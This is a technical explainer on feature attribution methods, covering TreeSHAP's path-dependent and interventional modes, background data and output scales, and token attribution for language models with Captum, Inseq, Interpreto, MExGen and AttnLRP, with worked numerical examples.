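A leaf of value $c$ contributes to $v(S)$ the product of $c$, a factor $o_i$ for each path column in $S$, and a factor $z_i$ for each path column outside $S$. Adding column $i$ to $S$ changes its factor from $z_i$ to $o_i$. The leaf's share of $\phi_i$ is therefore $c\,(o_i - z_i)$ times the Shapley-weighted average of the product of the other factors.

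Only one leaf of the two-column tree has a value other than zero. For the row (1, 1), its numbers are:

| Column | $z_i$ | $o_i$ | Average factor of the other column | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | $10 \times 1/2 \times 1 = 5$ |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | $10 \times 0 \times 3/4 = 0$ |

All training rows that reach the split on $x_2$ have $x_2 = 1$, so knowing $x_2$ appears to change nothing.

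In deeper trees, the Shapley weights depend on the size of each subset, so the algorithm keeps a separate running total for every size. If a path splits on the same column twice, the algorithm removes the first entry and merges the two. A path in a tree of depth $D$ contains at most $D$ columns, and the total time is proportional to $TLD^2$. Lundberg and colleagues report a runtime of 0.08 seconds for an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 columns.

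They developed TreeSHAP because older scores for trees could move in the wrong direction. Their example is a tree that predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. A second tree adds 10 to the risk whenever there is a cough, and splits on cough first. The Saabas method, which credits each split on the row's path with the change in average output, gives these scores for a patient with both symptoms:

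| | Fever, first tree | Cough, first tree | Fever, second tree | Cough, second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| TreeSHAP | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Cough matters more in the second tree, but its Saabas score falls from 40 to 25. Gain, a common importance measure that adds up the reduction in error at each split, has the same defect. SHAP still offers the Saabas method through `approximate=True`, with a warning that it puts too much weight on lower splits.

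### Training counts or background data

The TreeSHAP scores of (5, 0) differ from the (2.5, 2.5) computed at the start because the two calculations treat an absent column differently. Using the training counts is the path-dependent mode. SHAP also has an interventional mode for trees, which substitutes values from background data. The default setting, `"auto"`, chooses between them without asking:

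```python
shap.TreeExplainer(model)       # training counts: (5, 0)
shap.TreeExplainer(model, X)    # background data: (2.5, 2.5)
```

For the row (0, 0), both modes give (−2.5, −2.5). Averaging the absolute scores over the dataset gives:

| Mode | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| Interventional | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In path-dependent mode, $x_1$ looks three times as important as $x_2$, although the function is symmetric in the two. If the tree split on $x_2$ first, the scores would be swapped.

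A learning algorithm would not make the second split on this data, since every row that reaches it is the same. But the effect also occurs in more realistic data. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) each make up 1% of the rows and the other two combinations 49% each, the tree needs both columns to predict perfectly, and either works equally well as the first split. Starting with $x_1$ gives path-dependent scores of (4.95, 0.15) for the row (1, 1), while the interventional scores are (2.55, 2.55).

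Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, found the same problem in two trees that compute the same function and have almost the same statistical quality. For a sizeable part of the data, the column that path-dependent TreeSHAP ranked as most important differed between the two trees. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an example of two trees with identical leaves where a column's score changes sign from one tree to the other. This can matter legally because, as Filom and colleagues point out, US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision, and those factors shouldn't depend on the order of the splits.

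It is tempting to defend the path-dependent mode as an estimate of the conditional expectation, and Sarpong and Commey describe it as the empirical conditional expectation along the tree's splits. In the two-column tree, however, it differs from the true one:

| For the row (1, 1) | $v$ with $x_1$ known | $v$ with $x_2$ known | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 5 | 5 | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Path-dependent | 10 | 5 | (5, 0) |
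| True conditional expectation | 10 | 10 | (2.5, 2.5) |

In this data, $x_1$ is 1 whenever $x_2$ is 1, so the expected output given $x_2 = 1$ is 10. The algorithm still sends half the weight down each branch at the first split because it ignores what $x_2$ implies about $x_1$. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the path dependency problem. Filom and colleagues show that more training data doesn't generally fix it.

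The path-dependent mode needs no background data, and its running time doesn't grow with the size of a background dataset. The interventional mode is safer for ranking correlated columns, but the choice of mode matters much less when the columns are nearly independent, as in the fever and cough example.

### Should absent columns follow the correlations?

Researchers also disagree about whether to use the conditional or the interventional definition. Suppose a model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, which is an exact copy of $x_1$ in the data. Both features average 0, and both equal 1 in the row being explained. The interventional scores are (1, 0). The conditional scores are (0.5, 0.5), since knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$.

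Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, whose paper SHAP's documentation cites for the interventional mode, argue that a column the model ignores should score zero. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) explains that their argument separates real-world features from the model's inputs. A person's age affects their income, but changing the age field doesn't change the income field. Because an attribution explains the model, it should vary the inputs independently. This also avoids the need for a causal graph, a diagram of which real features influence which. Some other researchers apply interventions to the real features, and their "causal Shapley values" need such a graph.

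The conditional definition also requires estimating how the columns depend on each other, which is hard with many columns and introduces error. The R package shapr, which has a Python wrapper called shaprpy, specializes in these estimates.

The main argument for the conditional definition is that varying columns independently creates rows that could never occur, such as an eight-year-old with 20 years of work experience. The training data contains no such rows, so the model's outputs for them can be arbitrary. In the two-column tree, suppose the leaf for (1, 0) held 100 instead of 0. The predictions on the actual data and the true conditional scores would stay the same, but the interventional scores for (1, 1) would go from (2.5, 2.5) to (27.5, −22.5). A defender of the interventional definition could reply that the model does return 100 for (1, 0), and that an auditor should know this. That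 reply is fair only if such inputs can reach the model.

Credit for unused columns can also be useful. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, where a lender's model uses the neighbourhood as a proxy for race. If race is among the columns, a conditional score can reveal the proxy even though the model never reads the race column. The paper finds serious problems with both definitions, because conditional scores require modelling the dependencies between columns and interventional scores rely on unrealistic rows.

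*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice depends on the application. Interventional scores suit someone debugging a model or asking what would happen if an input changed. Conditional scores suit someone using the model to study relationships in the data, such as which health measurements carry information about mortality. Most software users want to know what their model does, so the interventional mode is usually the better fit. They can check how many of the filled-in rows are impossible, especially if two columns are nearly identical.

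### Handling correlated columns

Correlated columns also share credit, which can affect rankings. Suppose a forest uses two near-identical income columns about equally often, and each has a mean absolute score of 3, while age has 4. Age ranks first, although income as a whole may matter more. Summing the two income scores in each row, then averaging the absolute values of those sums, gives a joint score for income.

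SHAP can group columns before it computes the scores. With `hclustering="correlation"`, the masker, which fills in absent columns, clusters correlated columns and restricts the subsets accordingly. The results are Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. SHAP treats each cluster as a unit when comparing it with the rest of the table, so fewer filled-in rows mix related values from different people. It still has to separate the columns within a cluster, so some unrealistic rows remain. Clustering also leaves far fewer subsets to evaluate, so the exact explainer can handle up to about 100 columns instead of 15.

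### Errors from background data

Interventional scores are averages over the background rows, so a different background can give different scores. With (0, 0) as the only background row, the row (1, 1) in the two-column tree scores (5, 5). With (1, 1) as the only background row, it scores (0, 0). Both results are correct because they compare the row with different backgrounds. If a bank uses only approved applicants as background, the scores show how each feature contributes to the difference between an applicant's prediction and the average prediction for those approved applicants.

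A random sample also introduces noise. If 57 of 100 sampled background rows are (0, 0), each column scores 2.85 instead of 2.5, and the base value falls from 5 to 4.3. The typical error in each column's score is 0.25 with 100 background rows and 0.08 with 1,000. Running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, and SHAP's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000. Repeating the calculation with another random sample shows whether the ranking is stable.

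Replacing the background with its average row is much faster but assumes a linear model. The average row of the example data is (0.5, 0.5). If the tree treats 0.5 as 0, the base value becomes 0 instead of 5, and the scores double to (5, 5). For large problems, SHAP's documentation suggests using a single reference value or a k-means summary, which replaces the rows with a few cluster centres. Before using either, it is worth comparing the scores it gives on a few rows with those from a random sample of the background.

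SHAP sometimes uses only part of the background that the user supplies. Version 0.52.0 added a log message for this, but at the INFO level, which Python hides by default. A dataset-wide study should use one saved background sample for every batch, because otherwise the base value changes between batches and the scores aren't comparable.

### Log-odds and probabilities

TreeExplainer explains the model's raw output by default. For a binary XGBoost or LightGBM classifier, this is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. For a scikit-learn random forest, it is the probabilities of both classes. A SHAP value of 0.3 therefore means 30 percentage points for the forest but a change of 0.3 in log-odds for XGBoost, so average SHAP values from the two models aren't comparable until both use the same scale.

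The same step in log-odds can be large or negligible in probability:

| Change in log-odds | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 12% to 27% |
| 0 to 1 | 50% to 73% |
| 4 to 7 | 98.2% to 99.9% |

Feature rankings can depend on whether SHAP values are in log-odds or probabilities. Suppose one column often moves predictions from 4 to 7 in log-odds, and another just as often moves them from 0 to 1. The first column ranks higher if the SHAP values are in log-odds, but far lower if they are in probabilities. Log-odds suit questions about how the model computes its output, since boosted trees add up log-odds. Probabilities are usually better if a decision depends on them.

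Log-odds attributions can't be converted to probabilities one by one, because the conversion isn't linear. For example, if two background rows have log-odds of −4 and 0, the base value is their average, −2, which corresponds to a probability of 12%, but the average of their probabilities is 26%. To explain probabilities, the user can instead set `model_output="probability"`, which requires the interventional mode and therefore a background dataset. The same restriction applies to `"log_loss"`, which explains the error on each row.

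By default, SHAP checks that the scores and the base value add up to the model's output, although for trees it checks only the raw output. This catches cases where SHAP has read the model incorrectly, but not an unsuitable background dataset or an unintended mode.

### Interactions and shapiq

Shapley values split the joint effect of two columns between them, so a score alone doesn't show whether a column acts by itself. Lundberg and colleagues therefore introduced SHAP interaction values. For two columns, the joint effect is

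$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

With more than two columns, SHAP averages the joint effect of each pair over subsets of the other columns. Each column in the pair gets half of that effect, and a column's main effect is its ordinary score minus its shares of the joint effects. SHAP returns a matrix for each row of the data, with the main effects on the diagonal.

For the row (1, 1), the interventional joint effect is $10 - 5 - 5 + 5 = 5$. Each column gets 2.5 of it, and both main effects are zero, as expected for a function that consists only of an interaction between the two columns. With the training counts, the joint effect is $10 - 10 - 5 + 5 = 0$, so the path-dependent mode gives no interaction.

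For a dataset with $d$ columns, interaction values take about $d$ times as long to compute as ordinary TreeSHAP scores, and they need far more storage. With 100 columns, each row has 10,000 values, so 50,000 rows fill 4 gigabytes at eight bytes per value.

shapiq is a separate Python library for Shapley interactions. Its tree explainer supports scikit-learn trees, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, and the `max_order` setting extends the calculation to groups of three or more columns. It can compute exact interventional interactions of any order. Its default mode is path-dependent, though, so users who want the interventional one should choose it explicitly:

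```python
explainer = shapiq.TreeExplainer(
    model, mode="interventional", reference_dataset=X[:100],
    index="SII", max_order=2)
```

Here `"SII"` selects the Shapley interaction index, whose values can be scaled differently from SHAP's matrix entries, which are halved. Testing a library on the two-column tree shows which scaling it uses.

### Faster tree algorithms and current releases

Interventional TreeSHAP normally compares every explained row with every background row. With 10,000 explained rows and 1,000 background rows, that is 10 million comparisons per tree. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) presents Woodelf, an algorithm that avoids these pairwise comparisons. For each leaf, Woodelf counts how many background rows pass or fail each condition on the path, and computes the scores once for each pattern of passes and failures. It then looks up the pattern for each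 explained row. Woodelf also computes interaction values, and shapiq can use it through an optional package. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) addresses deep trees, where the number of possible patterns becomes very large.

Filom and colleagues have a similar method for CatBoost, whose trees use the same split across each level. The method stores the scores for every leaf in advance and uses the whole training set as background. For the path-dependent mode, shapiq uses the algorithm from *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026). Faster algorithms make larger backgrounds practical, but they don't change which definition a mode uses.

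The latest full release of SHAP is 0.52.0, from 28 May 2026, and a release candidate for 0.53.0 has followed. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) and its documentation list several changes that can alter a user's numbers:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 0.45.0, March 2024 | Models with several outputs return one array instead of a list of arrays |
| 0.47.0, March 2025 | TreeExplainer's default mode becomes `"auto"`, and KernelExplainer keeps 10 columns by default |
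| 0.47.1, March 2025 | Corrects scores for rows with missing values in newer scikit-learn tree models |
| 0.51.0, March 2026 | Fixes undefined path-dependent scores with small background datasets |
| 0.52.0, May 2026 | On a GPU, missing values follow the same branch as in the original XGBoost model |

The change in 0.45.0 can break old scripts without raising an error. For a random forest with two classes, `shap_values[1]` used to return every row's scores for the second class. It now returns the second row's scores for both classes, and `shap_values[:, :, 1]` returns every row's scores for the second class.

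## Attributing the output of language models

An attribution for a text classifier explains one logit by giving each input token a score, much as for an image classifier. A language model instead generates text one token at a time, predicting each token from the prompt and the output tokens before it. Each output token therefore has its own attribution.

For a prompt of 18 tokens and a response of 15, the scores on the prompt form a matrix with 15 rows and 18 columns, or 270 scores. Each output token also has a score for every output token before it, from none for the first to 14 for the last, which adds 105. Across a dataset, 375 scores per response are too many to read, so libraries reduce them, and the choice of reduction can change which token ranks first.

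### From embedding dimensions to one score per token

Up to three reductions happen, in this order:

1. Gradient methods score every number in a token's embedding, often thousands of them, and the library combines these into one score per token. Perturbation methods skip this step if they alter whole tokens.
2. The library combines the pieces of a word, or the words of a longer span.
3. It combines the scores for all the output tokens into one score per input for the whole response.

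Suppose a prompt has three tokens, "very", "un" and "happy", and the model responds with two tokens. With only two embedding dimensions, the scores might be:

| Input token | First output token | Second output token |
|---|---|---|
| very | (4, −3) | (3, −4) |
| un | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| happy | (0, 3) | (0, −2) |

Captum's source code sums over the embedding dimensions, so (4, −3) becomes 1. Inseq takes the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares, so (4, −3) becomes 5. Adding up the two output tokens then gives:

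| Reduction | very | un | happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over dimensions, first output | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum over dimensions, second output | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Norm over dimensions, first output | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Norm over dimensions, second output | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| **Response: signed sums** | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Response: absolute values of the sums** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Response: norms** | 10 | 3 | 5 |

Each of the three tokens ranks first in one of the last three rows. Signed sums preserve completeness, so with Integrated Gradients they still add up to the change in the output. However, the sum for "very" is zero because its positive and negative scores cancel. Norms show that "very" has large scores, but not whether it made the response more or less likely.

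Inseq used signed sums until version 0.3.3. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, the developers switched to the norm because Bastings and colleagues found in 2022 that it was more faithful on transformers, and because positive scores are easier to read as shares. The signed sum is still the better choice for checking whether a word counted against the response.

Inseq also divides the scores for each output token by their total, so they sum to one. In the example, the norms of 5, 2 and 3 become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, but so would norms of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03. The scores for a full stop that hardly depends on the prompt therefore have the same total as those for a word that depends on it completely, and an average over the response gives both tokens equal weight.

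### From word pieces to words and spans

In the example, "un" and "happy" are two pieces of one word. Starting from the signed sums, the word's score depends on how the library combines them:

| Combination | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | −1 |
| Mean | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Maximum | 3 | 1 |
| Largest magnitude, with its sign | 3 | −2 |

The word appears to support the second output token under the maximum, but to oppose it under the other three combinations. The sum preserves completeness, but it can favour words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces. Inseq uses the largest magnitude by default for spans. Interpreto's API lists the mean, maximum, minimum, sum and a signed maximum for its gradient methods.

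Interpreto's perturbation methods group tokens before altering the text, so they don't need this choice. If a user asks for scores per word, occlusion hides the whole word at once, which avoids testing fragments no writer would produce.

### Captum's template example

A wrapper called `LLMAttribution` scores the slots of Captum's prompt templates. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, illustrate it with a prompt about a lawyer named Dave:

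```python
template = "{} lives in {}, {} and is a {}. {} personal interests include"
slots = {"Dave": "Sarah", "Palm Coast": "Seattle", "FL": "WA",
         "lawyer": "doctor", "His": "Her"}      # value: baseline
inp = TextTemplateInput(
    template, values=list(slots), baselines=list(slots.values()))
llm_attr = LLMAttribution(ShapleyValueSampling(model), tokenizer)
result = llm_attr.attribute(
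    inp, target="playing golf, hiking, and cooking.")
```

The paper calls the input class `TextTemplateFeature`, but its name in the library is `TextTemplateInput`. Each slot is one feature, and the rest of the sentence stays fixed. To remove "Palm Coast", the method replaces it with the baseline "Seattle", so the model still receives a sensible sentence. Without baselines, Captum inserts an empty string, so removing "Dave" leaves the sentence without a subject.

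By default, the wrapper explains the log-probability of the target text. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so its log-probability is a sum:

$$\log p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

For ablation and Shapley values, the score for the whole text is therefore the sum of its tokens' scores, unless the user sets `attr_target="prob"`. Probabilities of whole texts are also tiny. For example, fifteen tokens with a probability of one half each have a joint probability of about 0.00003.

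Miglani and colleagues report these Shapley values for the three interests, to which the last two columns add the totals:

| Feature | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 | 1.18 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 2.23 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 | 1.32 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
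| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 | 0.54 |

The scores make sense as changes in the log-probability of each interest. The paper describes them as effects on the probability itself, but no probability can rise by 1.08. If they are changes in log-probability, the score of 1.08 for "Palm Coast" means that it makes golf about 2.9 times as likely as the baselines do. Miglani and colleagues also point out a possible gender bias, since "Dave" and "His" count towards golf and against cooking.

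"Palm Coast" has the largest effect on both golf and hiking, yet its signed sum is the closest to zero. A reader who saw only the scores for the whole response would conclude that the city hardly mattered. The score for hiking is also computed with golf already in the response. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so this score doesn't show how the city affects hiking in a response that begins differently.

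### Baselines, groups and targets

Captum's tutorial *Llama2 LLM Attribution* takes the same prompt and uses a mask to group city with state and name with pronoun, since each pair belongs together. This leaves three features. The tutorial draws baselines from lists of four name-pronoun pairs, two city-state pairs, and five occupations, which give 40 combinations. It averages over three trials, so another run may give different scores.

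Even these hand-written baselines contain mistakes. The occupation "engineer" turns the template into "is a engineer", and Sarah's pronoun is a lower-case "her" at the start of a sentence. These errors, as well as the change of person, may affect the model's output. Printing a few of the altered prompts before a long run would catch them.

Users also need to choose the target text carefully. In the tutorial, the model completes the prompt with "travel, golf, and hiking", but the code then computes attributions for a different text, about playing guitar. This is a legitimate way to study what would make the model write a given text, but it doesn't explain the model's actual response. Poché and colleagues recommend generating the response first and passing it to the library as the target. If the user gives no target, Captum generates up to 25 tokens without random sampling, so the target may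 differ from a response that a chat service produced with other settings.

Some tokenizers put a start marker in front of every text, including the target. In the version of the code that the tutorial uses, the score includes the marker's log-probability unless the user lists the marker in `skip_tokens`. Captum's current documentation no longer lists that argument for `attribute`, so it is worth checking the result's output tokens for the marker.

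Features can be larger than words, such as whole examples in a prompt. Miglani and colleagues gave a model four example reviews with labels, then asked it to classify a positive film review. All four examples lowered the score for "Positive", with Shapley values of −0.04, −0.28, −0.21 and −0.04. The largest drop came from the only example with a positive label. If the scores are log-probabilities, the four examples together cut the probability of "Positive" to 57% of its value without examples.

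In the tutorial's version of this experiment, the code adds an introductory sentence to the prompt whenever at least one example is present. The Shapley values divide the effect of that sentence among the examples, so part of each score may be unrelated to the example's content. Keeping the sentence in every prompt would remove the problem, though the prompt without examples would then read oddly.

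### Caching, gradients and images

Captum 0.8.0 reduced the compute for perturbation methods with key-value caching, which is on by default. Without caching, the wrapper scores a 15-token response by running the model 15 times per altered prompt, and each run processes one more token than the last. With caching, the model stores its intermediate results for earlier tokens, so each later run processes only the new token.

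Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* describes another option, `forward_in_tokens=False`, which runs the prompt and the complete response through the model in one pass. The documentation warns that the logits may differ slightly from those of real generation. The code that first supported the 0.8 methods lacks this option, so it probably arrived with version 0.9.0. For the prompt of 18 tokens and the response of 15, the counts are:

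| Method | Model runs | Token positions processed |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation, no caching | 285 | 7,125 |
| Ablation, caching | 285 | 608 |
| Ablation, one pass | 19 | 627 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 750, with backward passes | 18,750 |

A template with five features needs only 6 altered or original prompts instead of 19, which saves another two thirds.

Gradient methods use a separate wrapper, `LLMGradientAttribution`. According to the tutorial, it supports only the layer version of Integrated Gradients, but the 0.8.0 release notes on Ecosyste.ms list two more methods. `LayerGradientXActivation` multiplies a layer's activations by their gradients, and `LayerGradientShap` averages gradients over random baselines and noisy inputs. All three methods score only tokens, so they can't use templates.

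The gradient wrapper returns only the scores on the prompt and discards those on earlier output tokens. With gradient times activation, which scores every token the model reads, the discarded scores can be a large part of the total. Inseq can provide these scores, which are needed to check whether a model is mostly continuing its own text.

Captum's wrapper now also accepts images. In Captum's tutorial, Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 31 billion parameters, describes a photograph of a Volkswagen Beetle. A segmentation model divides the photograph into 14 regions, and Captum scores them by hiding one at a time. Users can sum the scores over part of the response, such as "two brown wooden doors", to see which regions those words depend on. The score for the whole response covers 21 tokens, including an end-of-turn marker that users may want to leave out.

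### Inseq and Interpreto

Captum's wrapper suits a careful study of one prompt, and it handles one prompt at a time. *Inseq* (2023) presents a toolkit for sequence generation in general, including machine translation and code. Interpreto, from December 2025, covers classification as well as generation. The three differ in what they explain by default and in what they produce for a corpus:

| | Captum's wrappers | Inseq | Interpreto |
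|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Text generators with a Hugging Face interface | Text generators, including translation models | Hugging Face classifiers and decoder-only generators |
| Explained by default | Log-probability | Probability | Logit |
| Units | Tokens or template slots | Tokens, words, spans | Tokens, words, sentences |
| For a corpus | User writes a loop | Dataset command, export to pandas | Concepts learned from activations |

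Scores from the three libraries can disagree just because the libraries explain different outputs by default, as SHAP scores do when one set explains log-odds and another explains probabilities. Doubling a token's probability raises its log-probability by 0.69, whether the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.002 or from 0.4 to 0.8.

Interpreto has ten attribution methods and two faithfulness metrics, insertion and deletion. Poché and colleagues tested it on more than 15 model architectures and on hand-built models with known answers. According to the paper, Interpreto's gradient methods multiply gradients by inputs by default, but the API page lists the default for `input_x_gradient` as `False`. The two settings give different scores, so it is safer to set the parameter explicitly.

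Inseq has aggregators for sub-words and contiguous spans, according to its release notes, although Poché and colleagues list it as lacking control over granularity. Its source code also supports chaining aggregators, so a user could, for example, merge word pieces first and then named phrases.

Inseq offers more choice of what to explain. Its contrastive functions explain the difference between two possible outputs, such as "barking" and "crying" after "All the dogs are". An ordinary attribution for "barking" also credits words that merely make a verb likely. These words support "crying" too, so much of their effect cancels out. Miglani and colleagues write that Captum also accepts custom functions of the logits, but according to its documentation, it accepts only the probability or log-probability of the target.

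Another Inseq command leaves out most of the matrix's rows. It compares the model's predictions for each output token with and without some context, and attributes only the tokens whose predictions differ a lot. In the release notes' example, the context is "George was sick yesterday." GPT-2 continues a sentence about his colleagues with "to the hospital. He said he was fine". The command attributes only "hospital", which it traces to "sick".

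For larger models, Inseq supports several GPUs and quantized weights, which use fewer bits per number. With 8-bit weights, the developers attributed the output of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 using less than 6 gigabytes of GPU memory. The newest version in the release notes, 0.6.0, dates from around 2024, so Inseq may need testing with recent models.

Interpreto analyzes datasets mainly through concepts rather than token scores. Its concept module collects a layer's activations over many texts, finds recurring patterns (the concepts), and estimates how much each one contributes to the output. Poché and colleagues describe a user whose emotion classifier makes mistakes even though the highlighted words look plausible. The concepts show that the model barely separates fear from sadness, which leads the user to discover that the data sources number their classes differently. Small runs take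 minutes on a consumer GPU, but training a large sparse autoencoder, a network that learns thousands of concepts, can take hours.

### Long prompts and models that return only text

Removing one token at a time is too slow for a long document. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2024) presents MExGen, a framework that scores large units of text first and then smaller ones. For a document of 40 sentences with 25 tokens each, ablating each token separately takes 1,001 model queries, while ablating each sentence and then only the tokens in the three highest-scoring sentences takes 116.

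The first pass can drop a sentence that matters. Ablation scores redundant cues near zero, so if two sentences state the same fact, the first pass can drop both, and the second pass does not analyze their contents.

MExGen also works without log-probabilities, which many commercial services don't return. It uses a scalarizer, a function that turns the generated text into a number, for example by measuring how similar the new response is to the original. Similarity can be closer than log-probability to what the user cares about, because a paraphrase might have a low log-probability but a very similar meaning. The scores then depend on the similarity measure as well as on the model.

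### Layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers

LRP needs only one backward pass per output token, but its standard rules assume that each layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Two transformer operations, normalization and attention, don't satisfy this assumption.

Many recent language models use RMSNorm, which, up to a constant, divides a vector by its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If the output is the first number, 0.6, multiplying gradients by inputs gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero. The scores sum to zero for every input, because scaling the vector by a positive number doesn't change the output. LRP avoids this problem by treating the length as a constant. Each input then receives the relevance of the corresponding normalized number, so the scores are 0.6 and 0.

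Attention computes a weighted sum, $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is a value from token $j$ and $a_j$ is its attention weight. Both depend on the input, so a rule has to divide the relevance between them. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 4 and −4, the output is 2. If LRP treats the weights as constants, the epsilon rule gives 3 to the first value and −1 to the second.

Attributions that treat attention weights as constant show which tokens the model used information from, but not why it attended to them. In a question about the city where Dave lives, "Palm Coast" supplies the answer, and the word "city" in the question helps direct attention to it. With constant weights, "city" gets no credit for directing attention.

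AttnLRP, the method that LXT implements, therefore gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the weights. In the example, the values get 1.5 and −0.5, and so do the weights. The weights come from a softmax over attention scores $z_i$, and the relevance of each attention score is

$$R(z_i) = z_i\Bigl(R(a_i) - a_i\sum_j R(a_j)\Bigr)$$

In the example, attention scores of 1.10 and 0 produce the weights. The first score's relevance is $1.10 \times (1.5 - 0.75 \times 1) = 0.82$, and the second's is 0. The weights' relevance totaled 1, so this step loses 0.18, much as a bias absorbs relevance in an ordinary layer. LXT then splits the 0.82 between the query and the key, the two vectors whose product gives the attention score, and the relevance passes through them to words like "city".

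Captum's language-model wrappers don't accept LRP, and Interpreto's ten methods don't include it, so LXT is the practical choice for applying LRP to PyTorch transformers. LXT needs 15 backward passes to attribute a 15-token response, while Integrated Gradients needs 750 at Captum's default settings.

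## Running a dataset and reducing it to global scores

Whichever library computes the scores, a study of a whole dataset follows the same steps:

1. Choose the rows. A random sample is safer than the first thousand, since many files are sorted by date or class. Measures that use the true labels need rows the model didn't train on.
2. Choose the output to explain.
3. Fix the baseline or background sample, the random seed and the package versions.
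4. Compute the attributions in batches, with the model in evaluation mode.
5. Store the scores with each row's number, true label and model outputs.
6. Reduce the stored scores to global ones.

For a PyTorch classifier on tabular data, steps 4 and 5 might look like this:

```python
model.eval()
ig = IntegratedGradients(model)
rows = []
for i, x, y in loader:                       # i: row numbers
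    with torch.no_grad():
        out = model(x)
    s = ig.attribute(x, baselines=baseline, target=1)
    rows.append([t.detach().cpu() for t in (i, y, out, s)])
ids, labels, outputs, S = (torch.cat(t) for t in zip(*rows))
```

The second step, choosing which output to explain, needs the most thought. Explaining the predicted class shows why the model made its prediction. Explaining the true class shows what counted for and against the right answer, which is useful for misclassified rows. Both choices let the explained output vary between rows, which can make a signed average misleading. Suppose a loan model has one output for "repay" and one for "default". Income might score +0.4 for a rich applicant predicted to repay, and +0.4 for a poor one predicted to default. The average is +0.4, although income pushes the two predictions in opposite directions. For signed averages, it is better to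 explain the same output on every row, as the code does with `target=1`.

Averaging the batch means is a common mistake. With 1,050 rows in batches of 100, the last batch has only 50 rows, but its mean would get a weight of 1/11 instead of 1/21. Splitting the work among processes can also give some rows too much weight. Captum's tutorial *Distributed Attribution* divides Titanic passenger data among several processes and computes a global average attribution. It uses PyTorch's `DistributedSampler`, which by default repeats a few rows if they don't divide evenly. Storing row numbers makes it easy to drop the duplicates.

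### Which features can be averaged

Averaging attributions over rows requires each feature to mean the same thing in every row. Table columns usually meet this requirement, but pixels in ordinary photographs don't. Token positions don't either, because the fifth token of one review doesn't correspond to the fifth token of another.

Some image data does pass, such as the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, which are centred and similar in size, and brain scans that have been mapped to a standard brain. For other images, the user can first reduce each heatmap to quantities that mean the same thing in every image, such as the share of the total score that falls on the animal, the background or a watermark. Captum's layer methods are another option, since a channel of a convolutional layer detects the same pattern wherever it occurs in the image. For text, users can average by word or by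 template slot.

### Four ways to average

Let $\phi_{ki}$ be the score of feature $i$ in row $k$, with $n$ rows in total, and $n_c$ of them in class $c$. The usual global scores are:

| Global score | Formula | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lvert\phi_{ki}\rvert$ | Direction, and whether the effect is common or rare |
| Signed mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \phi_{ki}$ | Effects that cancel between rows |
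| Per-class mean | $\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{k \in c} \phi_{ki}$ | Differences within a class |
| Normalized mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \frac{\lvert\phi_{ki}\rvert}{\sum_j \lvert\phi_{kj}\rvert}$ | How strongly the features affected each row |

The second fever-and-cough tree from the SHAP section shows the first two at work. It outputs 90 for patients with both symptoms, 10 for those with only a cough and 0 for everyone else. If the four combinations are equally common, the average output is 25 and the SHAP values are:

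| Patient | Output | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 90 | 30 | 35 |
| Fever only | 0 | 10 | −35 |
| Cough only | 10 | −30 | 15 |
| Neither | 0 | −10 | −15 |
| **Signed mean** | | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean absolute** | | 20 | 25 |

The signed means are zero because the positive and negative scores cancel, so someone who looked only at them would conclude that neither symptom matters. The mean absolute scores avoid this, but they don't show that both symptoms raise the risk. They also can't distinguish a column that scores 10 on 1% of the rows and 0 on the rest from one that scores 0.1 on every row, because both average 0.1. The maximum or the 99th percentile of the absolute scores can distinguish them.

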